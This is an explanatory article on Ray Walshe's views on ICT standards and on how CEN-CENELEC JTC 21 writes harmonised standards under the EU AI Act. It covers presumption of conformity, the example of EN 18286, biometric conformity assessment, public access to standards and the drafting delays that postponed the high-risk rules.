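# Ray Walshe on European Standards for the EU AI Act

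## Who Ray Walshe is and what he says standards do

Ray Walshe is an assistant professor at Dublin City University (DCU) who works on standards for information and communication technology (ICT). He has edited international standards on big data, and in 2021 and 2022 he directed the EU Observatory for ICT Standards, an EU-funded service that tracks which organisations are writing which technical standards.

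Standards have a legal role in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in 2026. The Act states in broad terms what certain AI systems must achieve. Much of the technical detail is to come from standards, which the European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 has been responsible for writing since 2021. Walshe has worked in that committee's international counterpart, in the Irish standards body, and on projects through which the European Commission funds standards work.

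### Career and roles

Walshe began his career as a software engineer, consultant and project manager for firms including Ericsson and Siemens, and joined DCU's School of Computing in 1995, according to *Asst Prof Ray Walshe*. The ADAPT Centre, the Irish research centre where he is a senior researcher, published that profile in about 2021, and some of the posts it lists have since ended. For example, he joined the OECD's network of AI experts in 2020, but the OECD's page *Ray Walshe* now lists him as a former participant.

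The Observatory belongs to StandICT.eu, a series of EU-funded projects that pay European experts to take part in international standards committees. Walshe told Irish Tech News in May 2019 that he chaired the project's expert advisory group. He still held that role in June 2021, when StandICT.eu (2021) also gave his title as director of the Observatory. DCU was a partner in the phase that ran from September 2020 to August 2023. That phase had €3 million to distribute over ten calls for applications. Harshvardhan Pandit chaired the advisory group in the next phase, according to StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows*.

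His international work has gone mainly through SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), the worldwide committee on AI standards. There he was lead editor of ISO/IEC 20547-3, a reference architecture for big data. A reference architecture describes a system's parts and how they fit together, so that different suppliers can design to the same plan. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *How standards for ICT help achieve the UN SDGs*, on a conference in 2020, calls him the standard's lead editor, and a conference biography, *Ray Walshe*, also lists him as editor of parts 1, 2 and 5 of the series. In the 2019 interview he was still hoping to see the architecture published "after many years of work by experts from all over the world".

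The undated conference biography, which has entries for 2021 and 2023, lists Walshe as SC 42's liaison to the European Commission, who keeps the committee and the Commission informed of each other's work. He may no longer hold that post. The *Annual Report 2025* of Ireland's national standards body, the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), lists the leadership posts its experts hold. The list includes a liaison to the Commission for the parent committee, JTC 1, but none for SC 42. The European Academy for Standardisation (EURAS), which promotes research and teaching on standards, made Walshe its vice president in July 2022, according to the ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT Senior Researcher Ray Walshe Appointed as the Vice President of EURAS* (2022).

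### The AI Act and the bodies that write standards

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. These are systems with certain listed uses, such as recruitment, or in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

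*AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorted the requirements of the draft Act under eight headings, and the final Act covers the same topics. A provider has to use training and test data that meet quality criteria, draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and build in automatic logging. Users must get enough information to interpret the output. People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also has to run a risk management system and a quality management system.

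An engineer cannot test a system against the word "appropriate". The Act gives no accuracy figure for a program that ranks job applicants, and no procedure for measuring accuracy. Harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's formal request, are supposed to supply that detail. They "translate legal requirements into technical specifications", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers may use other technical solutions, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard can gain a presumption that its system meets the law.

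Only three organisations can adopt European standards in this sense: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN is the European counterpart of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most industries, and CENELEC that of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. ISO and IEC have a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, and its subcommittee for AI is SC 42. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. CEN and CENELEC set up their own joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It adopts some texts from SC 42 and writes others itself.

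JTC 21 has grown large. NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI* reports over 80 experts at the February 2024 plenary in Dublin. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports more than 300 experts from 24 countries for the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, with over 1,000 more in national committees. The two counts may treat online participants differently. In *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, Hallensleben (2026), who chairs the committee, attributes its record size to the range of interests and application areas involved and to the high profile of AI.

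People normally join this work through a national standards body. In Ireland that means joining an NSAI subcommittee that "mirrors" the international and European ones, whose members follow drafts, comment on them and help decide how Ireland votes. One subcommittee, TC 2/SC 18, covers both the international AI texts from SC 42 and the European ones from JTC 21. It had 46 members in 2025, more than any other in NSAI's ICT structure. NSAI has a default voting policy so that no ballot goes unanswered, and it lets the public comment on drafts through a web portal. In 2019 Walshe recommended this route in Irish Tech News, telling readers who had time for expert groups on AI or cloud computing to contact NSAI. His conference biography lists him as a member of the NSAI committee that mirrors JTC 1 but does not mention a seat on JTC 21.

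### "An agreed way of doing something"

Walshe appears to have published nothing at length on JTC 21 or the AI Act's harmonised standards. His most recent substantial text on standards is a set of slides from 2022, two years before the Act became law, and the slides mention neither. His views on what standards do are general, not a verdict on the AI Act.

In those slides, *AI and Data Governance and Standards* (2022), Walshe defines a standard as "an agreed way of doing something", or "best practice by consensus". This definition centres on agreement and is broader than the one in EU law. Kamara (2025) explains in a lecture on digital laws and technical standards that Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous use.

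Walshe mostly wants people to agree on how systems fit together. He calls the development of ICT standards "interoperability by consensus", where interoperability means that products from different makers can work with one another, and a later slide has the equation "Standardization = Interoperability". On the same slide, he writes that manufacturing, medical and farm data are all "just DATA" and that data governance cannot be separated from data standards. This outlook fits his work as an editor of a reference architecture. If every sector describes and exchanges its data in the same way, a tool built for one can serve another.

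Walshe expects standards to bring an economic return, and said in 2019 that ICT standards "bring down international barriers to trade". He also expects them to make people trust products more. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on: Big Data/AI Standardization*, he described standards as an ingredient that businesses add to whatever they make or do, and confidence as "what our customers get out". He used nearly the same line in the 2022 slides, with citizens in place of customers. The slogan skips a step, because a buyer has no reason for confidence in a standard unless somebody checks that the maker followed it.

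Walshe, Casey and colleagues (2020) partly fill the gap in *AI and Big Data Standardization*, an article in the same journal issue. They looked for ways in which AI, big data and existing standards could help with each of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. They argued that AI and big data need "standardization, regulation and certification" if progress is to be social and environmental as well as economic. International standards, they wrote, provide a common vocabulary and detailed specifications, which governments and certifiers can then use to draw up regulation, certification schemes and legislation.

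That is the closest Walshe comes to the design of the AI Act. In the article, experts agree on a specification and lawmakers use it afterwards, whereas under the AI Act legislators set the requirements first and experts have to write specifications to fit them. One example in the article is closer to the European arrangement. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, worked with the UN body responsible for global vehicle regulation, and their collaboration was leading to technical standards to support rules on intelligent transport. Walshe was also familiar with the EU's procedures. His 2022 slides reproduce, without comment, passages from another EU law, the Data Governance Act, including one on an expert board that would help the Commission prepare requests for standards.

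### The 2021 landscape report and the Commission's work on AI risk

Walshe also emphasizes that standards go out of date. He calls them "living documents" in the journal introduction, and he made a similar point about surveys of standards in the June 2021 announcement of StandICT.eu's first catalogue of AI standards. He said the field was changing constantly, so "regular standardization landscape research exercises" were crucial to keeping up.

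StandICT.eu's *Landscape of AI Standards* is such an exercise. Lindsay Frost, chief standardisation engineer at the electronics company NEC, edited it, with Walshe and Silvana Muscella as series editors. It covers published and planned documents from the European bodies, from ISO, IEC and other worldwide organisations such as the engineers' association IEEE, and from China, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each document has one of ten broad labels, such as ethics, data, security or governance. The compilers left the question of which documents were fit for purpose to a later analysis of gaps.

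Nearly all the entries from the European standards bodies come from ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications. CEN has one entry, a 2019 roadmap for AI standardisation, but its summary describes what "federal agencies" should do and must have come from an American document. JTC 21 was only being formed that month and had no drafts to list. Frost's introduction is more useful on what was missing. Frost wrote that the catalogue would first be used to match standards against the need for clear regulation of AI, starting from questions that included how to detect bias in training data and how to test a system that keeps changing after release.

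The Observatory's AI group had already been helping the Commission with that kind of matching. In a forum post, Walshe, in *The EU Observatory For ICT Standards WG-AI*, reported that the group had produced a draft for the Joint Research Centre on standards related to AI risk. He named five members, himself included, with Frost as chair. (The launch announcement for the catalogue gives Walshe the title of chair, but his own post and the Joint Research Centre both give it to Frost.)

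Nativi and De Nigris thank the five by name in the report that followed. They collected nearly 140 AI-related specifications and cut them to about 90 by keeping those that dealt with AI risks, applied across sectors and came from European or international standards organisations. They matched these to the requirements of the draft Act, then read a smaller group in full to estimate how far each could put a requirement into practice. They left out biometrics. The analysis is theirs, but Walshe's role as an adviser is the most direct link on record between him and the standards behind the AI Act.

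Speaking about the Observatory in a 2021 talk to the Society for Standards Professionals, Walshe said, "To avoid silos the key is collaboration and not duplication," as quoted in the ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT Academic Speaks on Supporting International Standards Development* (2021). He preferred bringing experts together to creating new working groups. He did not address in that talk whether Europe needed its own AI standards alongside those of ISO and IEC.

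### What agreement among experts can settle

If two hospitals want to exchange patient records, they have to write dates in the same order. It hardly matters which order they choose, and the choice does little harm to anyone who had no say in it. The phrase "an agreed way of doing something" fully describes what the hospitals need.

With a program that screens job applications, someone has to decide how many suitable candidates it may wrongly reject, and whether it may make that mistake more often with women than with men. This choice does matter, and the people it could harm mostly have no say in it. The engineers could all agree on a threshold and still pick a bad one. Agreement is also hard to reach. According to *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies and the AI Act, technical specialists also dispute the concept of bias, and the existing international documents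 do not address it directly.

In principle, the EU's system keeps such choices away from standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says the original idea was that EU institutions would make the political decisions and standards organisations would make "purely technical" ones. But the AI Act's requirements mix the two. Ho-Dac (2023), a law professor, found that both the draft Act and the Commission's draft request tied standards to fundamental rights without any guidance on how the two relate. Some people inside JTC 21 have set limits on their own work. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation* (Caetano and Amirabdollahian, 2024) reports that Alessio Tartaro, who worked there on a standard for the skills of AI ethics professionals, told a 2024 workshop that the project would not determine what is ethically good or bad.

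Even so, Hallensleben makes the best case for relying on agreement. He says standardisation produces visible documents and an invisible consensus of "all relevant stakeholders" that gives the documents legitimacy. That consensus could support a judgement about acceptable risk if it really includes the people a system might harm, but not if it includes only suppliers.

In 2022 Walshe equated standardisation with interoperability, but in 2020 he and his colleagues had listed interoperability as one of nine needs, alongside fairness, safety and transparency. He does not explain in either text who should decide how much risk is acceptable when experts disagree.

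## How a standard gives legal requirements a practical form

Presumption of conformity gives some European standards legal weight. When a high-risk AI system follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal of the EU, authorities must initially presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Walshe does not appear to have discussed this rule in public. His phrase "agreed way of doing something" also describes thousands of documents that no authority has to take into account, because agreement among experts has no legal force on its own.

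### From a legal phrase to a cited standard

The EU has long regulated products such as toys and machinery in this way, under what it calls the New Legislative Framework. Gornet and Maxwell point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the AI Act borrows from these product safety rules, unlike other recent EU digital laws such as the GDPR, which covers data protection.

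The process starts with general wording, such as the "appropriate" level of accuracy in Article 15. Legislators deliberately kept the high-risk requirements abstract, according to Kilian and colleagues in *Making digital regulation work* (2025).

The Commission then sends a standardisation request. It issued the AI request in May 2023, when the Act was still a draft, and amended it in January 2025, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Adam Leon Smith's newsletter on AI standards. The request covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and sets out which legal requirements the standards should address.

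JTC 21 drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its plenaries and working groups as "European Counsellors". They can raise problems early if a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write the text.

Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews its substance. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes its reference (only its number and title) in the Official Journal. An annex matches the Act's requirements to clauses in the standard. Tretow (2026), writing in a German law journal, says that harmonised standards acquire practical force only through publication in the Official Journal. The Commission's review matters because standards bodies could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*.

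Once a standard is cited, Article 40 gives providers who follow it a presumption of conformity. Providers may follow another specification instead, even their own, but then have to document how it satisfies each legal requirement. The European Commission explains that following a cited standard shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

An authority can test a system and show that it fails a requirement, and the provider then cannot defend itself by showing that it followed the standard. The Act also lists shortcomings in harmonised standards among the possible reasons for non-compliance. Under Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission may then withdraw its citation.

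The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Article 40 applies to systems that follow harmonised standards "or parts thereof", according to the text reproduced on INNOQ's *Article 40*. A provider can therefore follow some clauses of a standard and gain the presumption only for the requirements those clauses cover.

### Four kinds of document

People often confuse the documents involved, and a company that relies on the wrong one may find that it has no presumption at all.

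| Document | Who produces it | Effect under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | None by itself, though a provider can use it as evidence |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's formal request | The same as any other European standard until citation |
| Cited harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, with a reference that the Commission publishes in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |
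| ISO/IEC standard | ISO and IEC | None by itself, though a provider can use it as evidence |

Even standards bodies blur the difference between a harmonised standard and a cited one. In July 2026 BSI, the British standards body, advertised its edition of the first AI Act standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", although the Commission did not cite the standard until October. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) more carefully said that the citation was expected later in the year.

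An ISO/IEC standard can gain legal effect indirectly, through a "normative reference" in a European standard. Such a reference makes the ISO/IEC standard necessary for following the European one. If the Commission cites the European standard, a provider must comply with both to get the presumption of conformity. Smith notes that the draft of the first AI Act standard deliberately avoided normative references so that companies could choose their own technical methods. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, may help a provider organise its evidence but gives no presumption of conformity under the Act.

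### EN 18286 and a recruitment system

The first AI Act standard to pass through all these stages was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to the entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. Its citation took effect on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard has a small link to Walshe's work, since StandICT.eu's entry for it, *Artificial intelligence*, lists Christian Grafenauer, one of the experts the project has funded, as convenor.

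A quality management system is the set of written procedures a company uses to control its own work. Under Article 17 of the Act, a provider's system must include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design, testing and data management, a plan for monitoring the product after sale, and a record of which managers and staff are responsible for what. EN 18286 sets out how to define, run and maintain such a system in any sector.

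Suppose a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286 in full. Before development starts, it decides which tests the program must pass, who will run them and who can stop a release. It keeps the test results. It also gives employers a way to report that the program is behaving oddly, and names a person who has to act on the reports. An inspector who doubts that these arrangements satisfy Article 17 has to show what is wrong with them.

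In the 2024 text of the Act, Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements for the AI system itself, which the European Commission identified in a recital to its standardisation request as Articles 9 to 15. Quality management is in Article 17, among the provider's duties. On that wording alone, the company could not be sure that EN 18286 would give it any presumption. The Commission nevertheless requested a standard for this purpose and has now cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17".

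Either way, the company still has a good deal to prove about the program:

- The training data have to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people who will apply, and the company has to have examined them for bias (Article 10).
- A recruiter has to be able to understand the ranking well enough to question it, and to override it (Article 14).
- The program has to be accurate enough for its purpose, and robust and secure (Article 15).
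- The company has to have found the risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights and reduced them to an acceptable level (Article 9).

According to CEN-CENELEC, EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But a procedure for checking data doesn't guarantee that the data are good. The company could test its program as planned, report that it wrongly rejects twice as many qualified women as men, and still have a working quality management system. A standard written for every sector can hardly set an acceptable error rate for hiring.

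The company must also carry out a conformity assessment before it puts the program on the market. For recruitment systems the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the company checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. No outside body has to take part, whether or not the company uses a standard. None of this establishes that the company complies with data protection or employment law, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act.

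### Biometric systems

A standard can also determine who checks high-risk biometric systems. These include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions, where the Act allows such uses.

Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Common specifications, a substitute that the Commission can adopt itself, have the same effect. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority carries out the examination instead.

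A provider cannot choose internal control if the necessary standards do not exist or if it applies only part of them. The same is true for any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction. Following EN 18286 does not allow a provider to use internal control, because that standard covers the provider's organisation rather than the requirements for the system. A company that followed only EN 18286 for a face recognition product would still have to go to a notified body. Once the Commission has cited standards on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, the company could apply them and carry out the assessment itself.

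So for some of the most sensitive systems in the Act, more standards can mean less outside scrutiny before sale. This makes sense if the standards are specific enough that an honest provider and an independent assessor would reach the same result. If the standards mostly prescribe procedures, the result depends heavily on the provider's own judgement, and the case for outside assessment is stronger.

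### Do standards turn the law into practice?

Nobody has been able to test this yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and the amended Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). No companies have a record of using EN 18286 that could be compared with companies that do without it. For now, the case rests on argument and on what people in the field expect.

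The European Commission expects harmonised standards to give providers a clear path to compliance and to lower their risk of legal challenges. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, describes the characteristics the standards should have, such as being clear and prescriptive enough to apply and suiting many sectors and types of AI system. The brief is a useful specification, but it predates the standards, so it cannot show that they meet it. CEN-CENELEC reasonably says that harmonised standards "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice", but its claim that EN 18286 "changes everything" is a strong one for a standard centred on one article of the Act.

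Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations. They treat standards as the means of making the Act's requirements more prescriptive, but their interviewees worried about the time and money needed to apply the standards, and smaller companies had the most difficulty. The interviews are good evidence of providers' concerns in advance, but they cannot show whether the standards work, since in 2025 there was no cited AI Act standard to use.

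Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, favour harmonised standards but give technical reasons why AI is unusually hard to standardise. Systems can behave randomly, so the same test may give different results. Their behaviour also depends on the data used to build them, and the methods for evaluating them are immature. JTC 21 has to choose methods for assessing many properties of AI systems while researchers still disagree about them, whereas a standard for ladders can rely on a settled way of measuring strength.

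Gornet and Maxwell argue that compliance with fundamental rights depends on context and needs a judge, an objection that better measurement would not remove. The recruitment program might, for example, give a lower rank to applicants who cannot work nights, and this might exclude more women than men. Under EU equality law, such a rule can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A hospital that has to staff a night ward might be able to justify it, but an office that closes at six could not. The program and its statistics are the same in both cases, so no threshold in a standard could separate the lawful use from the unlawful one.

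The usual reply is that standards don't need to decide such questions and can instead prescribe the process, the testing and the documentation. A standard could require the provider to measure how each ranking rule affects men and women, to record the reason for keeping a rule that affects them differently, and to tell employers about it. A court would then have evidence that a rejected applicant usually can't provide today. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation and helped with EN 18286, supports the standard on similar grounds. According to CEN-CENELEC, the standard turns legal requirements into processes that people can verify.

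This is the best argument for standards like EN 18286, and it answers much of what Gornet and Maxwell say. But accepting it also means conceding that if the standard covers only the process, the provider still does not know whether its night-shift rule is lawful, and so has less legal certainty than the promise suggests.

Limiting standards to process answers only part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection that political decisions pass to technical committees. A committee that tells providers how to test for bias has to say what counts as bias. One test might compare the shares of men and women the program recommends, while another compares the shares of suitable men and women it wrongly rejects. A program can pass one test and fail the other, and choosing between them partly involves deciding what fairness means.

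Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation, ANEC and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. They can comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies have a formal vote.

### Who can read the standards

People outside the committees need to be able to read standards that carry this much legal weight, but standards bodies normally sell their texts. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and the Irish organisation Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on the safety of toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused to release them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

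On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It treated harmonised standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The judgment gives a rejected job applicant, or a charity acting for one, strong grounds to ask the Commission for the text of EN 18286. It did not abolish copyright in standards or require CEN and CENELEC to publish them online for free.

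It also did not settle whether the public may see how a standard came about. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Commission that JTC 21 publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle of standardisation and pointed to the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. Participants are reminded of the code at the start of every meeting, but this does little for people who do not attend.

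The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the same issue. In a letter to the Commission's president on 30 April 2026, she noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

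## How JTC 21 writes the standards and why they are late

The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. By late October 2026 only one of them, EN 18286, had come out. By then the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing.

### What the Commission asked for

The standardisation request of May 2023, known as M/593, covers ten areas: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months, and must explain what they have done to involve small companies and civil society.

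A second request, M/613, replaced the first in 2025 and refers to the final text of the Act. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter dates the change to January, but EPRS dates it to June, and JTC 21's timeline to the second quarter.

### Who does the writing

JTC 21 divides the work among five working groups, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). One group advises on strategy and looks for gaps and contradictions between the drafts. The "operational aspects" group covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the "engineering aspects" group covers datasets, bias and the testing of vision and language systems. A fourth group writes a "trustworthiness framework" covering topics such as logging and human oversight, and the fifth deals with cybersecurity.

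JTC 21 surveyed its participants in spring 2025, and 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The European Commission cites the survey as evidence that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. But ETUC warns that the replies may not be representative, and "independents" could include consultants whose clients are AI companies.

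### How EN 18286 got through

Within a working group, an editor prepares a draft, members comment on it, and the editor proposes an answer to each comment. Members who disagree can file a "reconsideration request", which the group discusses at a meeting. This can take a long time. The risk management draft had more than 400 requests in late 2025.

The Commission also reviews the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials read all of them and found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In November the Commission said it would assess every requested standard before its Public Enquiry. This should catch legal faults before thousands of people read the text, but it adds another step that can delay a draft.

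The Commission's checklist covers, for example, whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce its tests. Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. As a quality management standard, EN 18286 can hardly meet this criterion, so the Commission presumably applied it loosely.

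The draft, prEN 18286, was the first of the requested standards to reach Public Enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body without belonging to it. The Enquiry closed in January 2026, and the draft failed because too few national bodies had voted for it and those that had did not represent enough of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments. The editor prepared answers, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the remaining disagreements.

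CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, nearly six months after the Enquiry closed, and the Commission took another three months to cite it. A draft that fails its Enquiry normally needs a second ballot, the Formal Vote, before publication.

### Missed deadlines

In April 2025, the month of the first deadline, CEN and CENELEC said that "the work will extend into 2026", according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). Their target at the time was August 2025. Later in April, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies. In May, the Commission told JTC 21 to take responsibility for its work but acknowledged significant progress on several drafts, according to *EU's AI standard setters told to step up, while progress is acknowledged* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

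EPRS says the second request set the next deadline at August 2025, but a JTC 21 presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives August 2026. The later date seems more plausible, since a request adopted in June could hardly be met in full by August. The presentation, from September 2025, projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, so even on JTC 21's own plan, providers would have had little or no time to apply the standards before they had to comply.

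The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In November JTC 21 presented a new calendar in Copenhagen, with strict time limits for resolving comments. Under that calendar, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was supposed to enter its Enquiry on 23 January 2026, but in February ETUC reported that it was still at the Commission review stage.

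The table gives the latest detailed news of each draft, mostly from ETUC's newsletters of December 2025 and February 2026. Portail Qualité still listed the drafts as under development in July 2026, and EPRS wrote in October that only EN 18286 was finished.

| Subject | Standard or draft | Last reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
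| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to the Commission before Enquiry, with a revised scope awaiting approval (February 2026) |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1, later split into three parts | Sent to the Commission before Enquiry (February 2026) |
| Logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | In Enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2, as numbered in February 2026 | About to go to the Commission (February 2026) |
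| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Working draft open for comment (December 2025) |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under extensive redrafting after Commission comments (December 2025) |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | New editorial team at work, Enquiry hoped for by February 2026 (December 2025) |

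Portail Qualité's July list shows separate parts of prEN 18229 for logging, transparency and human oversight. It includes no general draft on accuracy and robustness, but it covers only major standards, so JTC 21 may have moved that work to another number.

### Why the work is slow

Standards often take a long time. Smith points out that the revision of the European cement standard has taken over a decade so far. Makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments because cybersecurity standards for their products were not ready until 2025. CEN and CENELEC had less than two years to meet the first deadline for the AI standards, and the Act itself was unfinished for more than half of that time, so it isn't surprising that they missed it. The usual slowness of consensus is a weaker excuse for the drafts still unfinished in late 2026, more than two years after the Act became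 law.

The standards are also late because the Commission wants them in areas where, as Smith puts it, "there is no existing state of the art". Walshe does not appear to have commented in public on the timetable or the delays, but his 2022 definition of a standard as "best practice by consensus" helps explain the difficulty. Experts can't easily agree on the best practice for measuring bias if few people have an established practice.

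The drafts have advanced in an order that fits this explanation. The standard on quality management systems, which companies have run for decades, came out first despite receiving 1,288 comments. In February 2026 the drafts on datasets and bias had not yet reached the Commission for the check before Enquiry. One finished standard is weak evidence, though, and other things could have delayed those drafts. For example, ETUC was still asking for more contributions to the datasets draft in its December newsletter.

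JTC 21's size seems to have made the delays worse. JTC 21 said in a September 2025 presentation that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. In November the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A committee with hundreds of members may still lack people who can both test a machine learning system and write a requirement that an inspector can check.

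The experts also argued about the scope of the standards and how to run the committee. In December 2025 the working group was still clarifying which organisations the risk management standard would apply to. In a post for the AI Standards Hub, Smith describes heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance. These arguments must have taken time, but it is hard to say how much, because JTC 21 does not publish its minutes.

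The short timetable explains the first missed deadline well, and the lack of settled methods probably explains most of the later delays. A smaller committee might have argued less, but it would still have had to decide how to measure bias.

### The October 2025 measures

The emergency measures changed the procedure in two ways, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its Public Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a Formal Vote.

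The law firm CMS reports that several members of JTC 21 warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still receive each draft "for information and final comments", and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. They called the measures exceptional and temporary. The Commission supported them.

The reply is only partly convincing. An expert who comments on a nearly finished text has less influence than one who helps write it, especially when the committee is short of time. The Enquiry is a safeguard, since national bodies used it to reject the first version of prEN 18286. But that draft was about to enter its Enquiry when the boards met, so its history is weak evidence of how well a small drafting group works.

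Skipping the Formal Vote also delays corrections, because if a draft passes its Enquiry, JTC 21 will deal with the comments only in the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer group finds that a test for bias leaves out older applicants, but enough national bodies vote yes. CEN and CENELEC could publish the test unchanged, and if the Commission then cited the standard, providers could rely on it until a revision came out. A national body that wants a correction in the first version therefore has a reason to vote against the whole draft, which could cause the delay the measures are meant to avoid.

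### How the delay changed the law

By September 2025 governments were discussing whether to postpone the high-risk rules. Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reports that Denmark, which then chaired the Council of the EU, asked the other member states whether the late standards could justify a "pause". Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*.

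On 19 November the Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support were available. The final law has fixed dates instead:

- For systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, the rules apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.
- For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

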